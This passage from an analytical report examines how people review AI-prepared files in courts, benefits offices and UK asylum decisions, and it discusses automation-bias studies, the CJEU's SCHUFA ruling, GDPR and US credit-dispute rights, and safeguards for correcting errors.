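| Requirements judged correctly | 88% | 94% |
| Average time per requirement | 49 seconds | 37 seconds |
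| Found defects that should prevent a judgment | 8 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Found defects that should reduce the amount | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 |

The assistant alone was right on about 93% of requirements, so most of the improvement may have come from the software rather than from how people used it. The students corrected most of its mistakes, but they also accepted some mistakes that students working without it had avoided.

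The accuracy figure does not show who benefited. One requirement was that the evidence support the amount owed when the original lender wrote off the debt. The published rates imply that students wrongly failed 26 valid cases on it without the assistant and nine with it, while the defects they missed fell only from three to two. On this requirement, the assistant mainly helped creditors with valid claims. Debtors gained more from the check on whether the creditor had requested more than it originally claimed, which accounts for the 17 of 18 defects found.

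The study has several weaknesses. The students were new to the task, while court staff often have months of experience. The students also had more than twice as much time as the court's attorneys and worked from an explicit checklist, so the group without AI probably did better than it would in practice. With only four minutes, people might gain more from the assistant, or they might stop checking it. The test contained few serious defects, and one session cannot show whether people grow careless over months of use. Nobody received the assistant's recommendations without citations, so the experiment does not show how much the citations helped. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court.

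### What makes review work

**Links to the source.** Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues (2024) that helps to separate the effect of pointing readers to a passage from the effect of summarising it. In the experiment, 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

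In Lijo's model, if links halve the average time to find an error, from 5 minutes to 2.5, the share of files that end up wrong also halves, from 0.85% to 0.42%. Links help less with omissions, because software cannot link to a passage it never found. Ziadeh and Knoche also warn that tired readers may look only at what the AI highlights.

The court assistant partly avoids this problem by running through the same list of questions for every case, so it flags missing evidence. A benefits office could similarly have its software check whether each applicant's working hours have changed, and show staff the answer or a blank. Such a list would have helped with Ana's letter, but it covers only the facts that somebody thought to include.

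**Accurately reported error rates.** People need to know how often a tool is wrong to decide how carefully to check it. Lijo tested this using AI models, rather than people, as reviewers. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewing model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the instructions gave the true rate.

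People may react less strongly. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, and this had no clear effect on how participants treated the next seven. Participants may have judged each value on its merits, or people may be slow to learn a tool's error rate from experience. If they are slow to learn it, an office should tell them the rate, which it would first have to measure. To be 95% confident that software gets fewer than 0.85% of files wrong, an office would have to check 352 files and find no errors.

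In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants who spent longer on the task caught more errors, after adjusting for other differences, but also rejected more correct values. An office that responds to faster software by giving each caseworker more files therefore risks losing the checks it relies on. It could instead use some of the saved time to check the fields that most affect the decision, rather than minor details such as the spelling of an employer's street.

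*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial covering 4,681 reports of possible child abuse or neglect in the US. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For randomly selected families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child's removal from home, but they were free to ignore it. Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall investigation rate did not change.

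The teams did not simply follow the score, which was based on past child welfare records. They also had the caller's account of what was happening now. Their notes suggest that the score led them to discuss information it did not include, such as changes in the family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the score than the score would have done alone. But the tool predicts risk rather than reading documents, and the trial did not test whether the teams' freedom to disagree with the score caused the improvement.

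Ana's caseworker was also free to disagree, but she saw only the software's version of the file. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on AI when they see its recommendation before forming their own view. For a decisive field such as monthly pay, an office could have a clerk type the figure from the payslip without seeing the software's reading, then check the payslip again whenever the two differ. If the software misreads 2% of these figures, the clerk mistypes 3% and their errors are independent, both would be wrong on at most 0.06% of payslips. A crease in the payslip could cause both to misread the figure, so the real rate would be somewhat higher. Typing one number takes a few seconds, but checking a summary of a four-hour asylum interview this way would require someone to write a second summary.

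## Whether the person affected can find and correct the error

If the caseworker misses the errors in Ana Petrova's file, Ana is probably the only other person who could notice them. She knows what she earned in May, that she has never received a rent supplement and that she sent a letter from her employer. For this knowledge to help her, five things have to happen:

1. Ana learns that software prepared her file.
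2. She sees what the software produced.
3. She shows that it is wrong.
4. The office corrects every copy.
5. The office reopens the decision.

If each of the five steps happens in 80% of cases, independently of the others, 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of people get a new decision. If only 10% of people see the output, at most 10% can get a new decision, however much the other steps improve.

People can sometimes correct an error without knowing that software caused it. If a refusal letter gives Ana's average income as €1,680, she can see that the figure is wrong and correct it. But the refusal letter won't mention the employer's letter that the software left out, so she is much less likely to discover that omission.

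### What people lose when a step counts as clerical

The EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems in areas such as benefits and hiring to tell the people affected, and gives those people a right to an explanation of decisions based on such systems. Neither rule covers a payslip reader that qualifies for the Article 6(3) exemption. The EU database lists exempted systems, but Ana could not learn from it whether an office had used one on her file.

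The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Ana can ask for a copy of her data and have it corrected, or completed if something is missing. The office must also pass corrections on to anyone it sent the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

Ana can use the payslip to prove that the pay figure is wrong, but to disprove the false match she would need the other district to confirm that she receives no supplement. If the error were in a summary, she might have to argue about which facts matter.

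A correction can also be undone. If the office deletes the supplement from Ana's file but leaves her record linked to Anna's, the next matching run may put it back. The Ministry of Justice's manual overrides prevent this, but the person who corrects the file has to know that the link exists.

Correcting a record does not by itself change the decision, so the person affected normally has to appeal as well. In the UK, people have one month to challenge most benefit decisions, and agencies normally have one month to answer a request for personal data. Someone who waits to see their file before appealing could miss the deadline.

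### The SCHUFA ruling

A German loan refusal led to the most important ruling on whether preparatory work can count as a decision. A lender turned down a woman, whom court papers call OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

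The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) did not accept that this settled the matter. Article 22 of GDPR protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the ruling in case C-634/21, applied the article's three conditions to the score:

- There must be a decision. The court read this word broadly enough to include calculating a score.
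- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling.
- It must affect the person significantly. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The EU Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. If scoring counted only as preparation, the court reasoned, the German credit agency SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

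Such scoring is now prohibited unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Where a law authorises it, people must at least be able to give their point of view, challenge the decision and get a human to intervene. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, notes that both the credit agency and the lender must comply.

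### Could the ruling cover a match or a summary?

No court seems to have applied the ruling to record matching, extraction or summaries. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding that banks relied on it heavily. The same reasoning could cover other outputs if people rely on them as much.

A record match is probably the best candidate for an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. If a benefits office refuses nearly everyone whose file shows a second supplement, the match determines the outcome much as SCHUFA's credit score did. An agency could reply that the GDPR's preamble describes these decisions as "evaluating personal aspects", whereas matching only establishes who someone is. But Article 22 covers automated processing "including profiling", which suggests that other processing can qualify too.

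A misread pay figure can be just as decisive, because an average above the limit always leads to refusal. But if that were enough to make the figure a decision, every income figure that software copied into a form could count as one, and a court would probably look for a narrower interpretation.

Summaries are the hardest case because a summary has no set value, such as a low score, that almost always leads to refusal. An applicant would have to show that officials rarely looked beyond the summary. Records of how often officials opened the transcript would help, but the agency holds them.

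The court's concern about a gap in protection also applies less when an agency runs its own software, because the agency can find out what the software did. It applies more when one organisation matches the records and another acts on the result, as with background checks.

### What later rulings add

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on case C-203/22, sets out what explanation the customer could expect. The company that made the assessment must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the person understands which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, but it may be appropriate to explain how different data would have changed the result. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must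 show the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

This kind of explanation would work well for Ana's misread payslip, because it would show her the €1,840 and tell her that a lower figure could have changed the result. It would be less useful for the missing letter. A list of the data used does not include what the software ignored, so Ana would have to notice herself that the letter was absent.

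Regulators have begun to enforce the SCHUFA ruling. datenschutz-notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes an Austrian case in which an energy supplier confirmed a customer's online application and rejected it about a minute later. The regulator found no human involvement and prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating scores for automated decisions about that customer without the customer's consent. It allowed the supplier's own automated screening because it was necessary for a contract, but reprimanded the supplier for telling the customer too little. Hamburg's regulator fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to properly explain automated rejections of credit card applications.

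In another case, a credit agency denied making any automated decisions. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that the court disagreed because third parties relied substantially on the agency's scores. All of these cases are about credit assessments, so they strengthen the SCHUFA ruling but don't extend it to other kinds of preprocessing.

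### Disputes and notice in the US

US law gives people more specific rights over reports that outside companies compile about them. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must tell them so and name the bureau, and the person can then get a free copy. An employer must send a person their background check and a description of their rights before rejecting them because of it. But the law sets no fixed waiting period and does not require the employer to keep the job open until a dispute ends.

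A bureau normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute, and must correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it cannot verify. Someone with a stranger's debt in their file therefore does not have to prove whose debt it is. After a deletion, the person can ask the bureau to notify employers who received the report in the last two years and others who received it in the last six months. Those recipients do not have to reconsider their decisions.

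In the FTC's 2013 study, about four in five people who filed disputes had a credit report changed. However, a bureau may correct one entry and leave another. When the FTC followed up in 2015 with 121 participants who had unresolved disputes, 84 still believed something in their report was wrong, and 42 of those planned to give up. The FTC had helped participants review their reports, so people who review theirs alone may fare worse.

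Disputes also go through preprocessing. In 2012 the CFPB reported that credit bureaus passed about 85% of disputed items to the companies that had supplied the data. The bureaus converted the disputes into short codes and might not forward people's supporting documents. The industry later added support for attachments to its system, but problems continued. In January 2025 the CFPB ordered Equifax to pay $15 million over its handling of disputes, including for ignoring evidence and letting deleted errors reappear.

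Federal enforcement has probably weakened since the CFPB withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. People therefore have to rely more on suing, which *TransUnion v. Ramirez* made harder in federal court.

These rights also require a report from an outside company. If an employer's own CV parser misses Ana's diploma, there is no such report, and she gets no notice.

### The legal opinion on the UK asylum tools

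Illingworth points out that asylum applicants in the UK can correct the record of their interview but cannot see the AI summary of it. In March 2026, Open Rights Group published *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion it had commissioned from the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. The opinion concludes that not telling applicants about the tools is likely to be unlawful.

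The barristers argue that fairness requires the Home Office to tell applicants that it uses AI and how, and to give them the summary. A mistake could send someone back to persecution, and the applicant is well placed to spot it. They also argue that the Home Office would breach data protection law if a summary is inaccurate, or if applicants get no explanation or cannot see the summary to correct it. UK law has an exemption for immigration control, but the barristers could not foresee how it would apply here.

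The barristers also argue that officials must consider all the relevant evidence when they decide a case, and may fail to do so if they rely on a summary that leaves some of it out. They accept that this problem does not arise if officials properly consider the whole transcript.

The Home Office had already said that it does not tell applicants about the AI summary because the summary is an additional aid and does not replace reading the transcript. On 27 April, Norris told Parliament that the department does not give applicants details of its processes or tools, that it had not changed this for AI, and that existing quality checks would deal with errors. According to Bot Mutiny, a spokesperson repeated in October that staff cannot use the tools in isolation. That month, Open Rights Group found that applicants were still not told and that the department planned no independent audit.

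The government's answer is a good response to the argument about missing evidence if officials read everything. The barristers had found no clear guidance requiring them to, but Norris later said it was mandatory. Alsherif and Deen (2026) object in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that caseworkers do not have to check the AI's output against the original. An official could read the transcript and then rely on a faulty summary when writing the decision two weeks later.

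The answer does less to address fairness and data protection. A summary with the wrong date of arrest contains inaccurate personal data even if the official also reads the transcript. But no court seems to have ruled on these arguments, and a campaign group hired the lawyers who wrote the opinion.

If applicants were shown the summary, many would need a translation, and some would dispute its emphasis rather than its facts. But the Home Office already lets applicants correct the interview record, so it could send the summary with that record. Applicants would also look for omissions, which are difficult for AI checkers to detect. They can appeal a refusal without seeing the summary, and the barristers count a robust appeals process as a safeguard. However, the barristers cite a press report that each appeal costs about £4,000, so catching an error before the decision could also save money.

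### What each safeguard can catch

The table compares four safeguards. The entries are judgements based on how each one works, not measured rates.

| Safeguard | Misread value | Omission | False match | Outdated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the source beside each field | Usually | Rarely | Rarely | No |
| Asking the person before acting | Usually | If they can see what is missing | Usually | Usually |
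| Logging corrections | Repeats | Repeats, once someone notices | Repeats | Repeats |
| Sampling errors by group | In the sample | If checkers read the full source | If checkers have better identity data | If checkers have newer data |

Showing the source works best for values that someone can compare at a glance, such as the misread digits in Beck and colleagues' experiment. The pilot version of the asylum summariser had no source references because its designers wanted to reduce technical complexity. The barristers suggest replacing the summary with an index, which might list paragraphs 10, 34 and 56 as mentioning torture. An index can also miss a paragraph, but officials using it would read the applicant's own words instead of a paraphrase.

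Asking the person covers the widest range of errors. HMRC now contacts Child Benefit claimants before it suspends payments. The message has to show which documents the office used so that the person can spot omissions. For example, Ana could answer this note in a minute: "We used your payslips for March, April and May. We did not use your employer's letter." An office should not treat silence as agreement, because people have little reason to report errors in their favour and some will not receive or understand the message.

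A log of corrections can help the office find other people whose files contain the same error, though it doesn't help the first person affected. The log should also record who received the wrong data, so that the office can correct their copies. According to Norris, the Home Office logs the questions staff ask its AI tools and can audit them. These records could help trace the cases affected by a bad answer, but only after someone has recognised that the answer was bad.

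Sampling can find errors that nobody has reported, and it is the only one of the four that can reliably show whether some groups get more of them, but it needs large samples. Suppose a summariser makes serious errors in 5% of cases for one nationality and 10% for another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, an office would need to check about 435 summaries from each group, more than twice the Home Office's entire sample from live use. The department had already acknowledged that its pilot was too small to test fully for differences between groups.

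Outsiders can help people find and correct errors if those people know whom to ask for their data. According to datenschutz-notizen, the privacy group noyb coordinated data requests from 2,440 people about the credit agency CRIF and analysed more than 40,000 records of queries about them. Asylum applicants could request their summaries in the same way, but first someone would have to tell them that the summaries exist.
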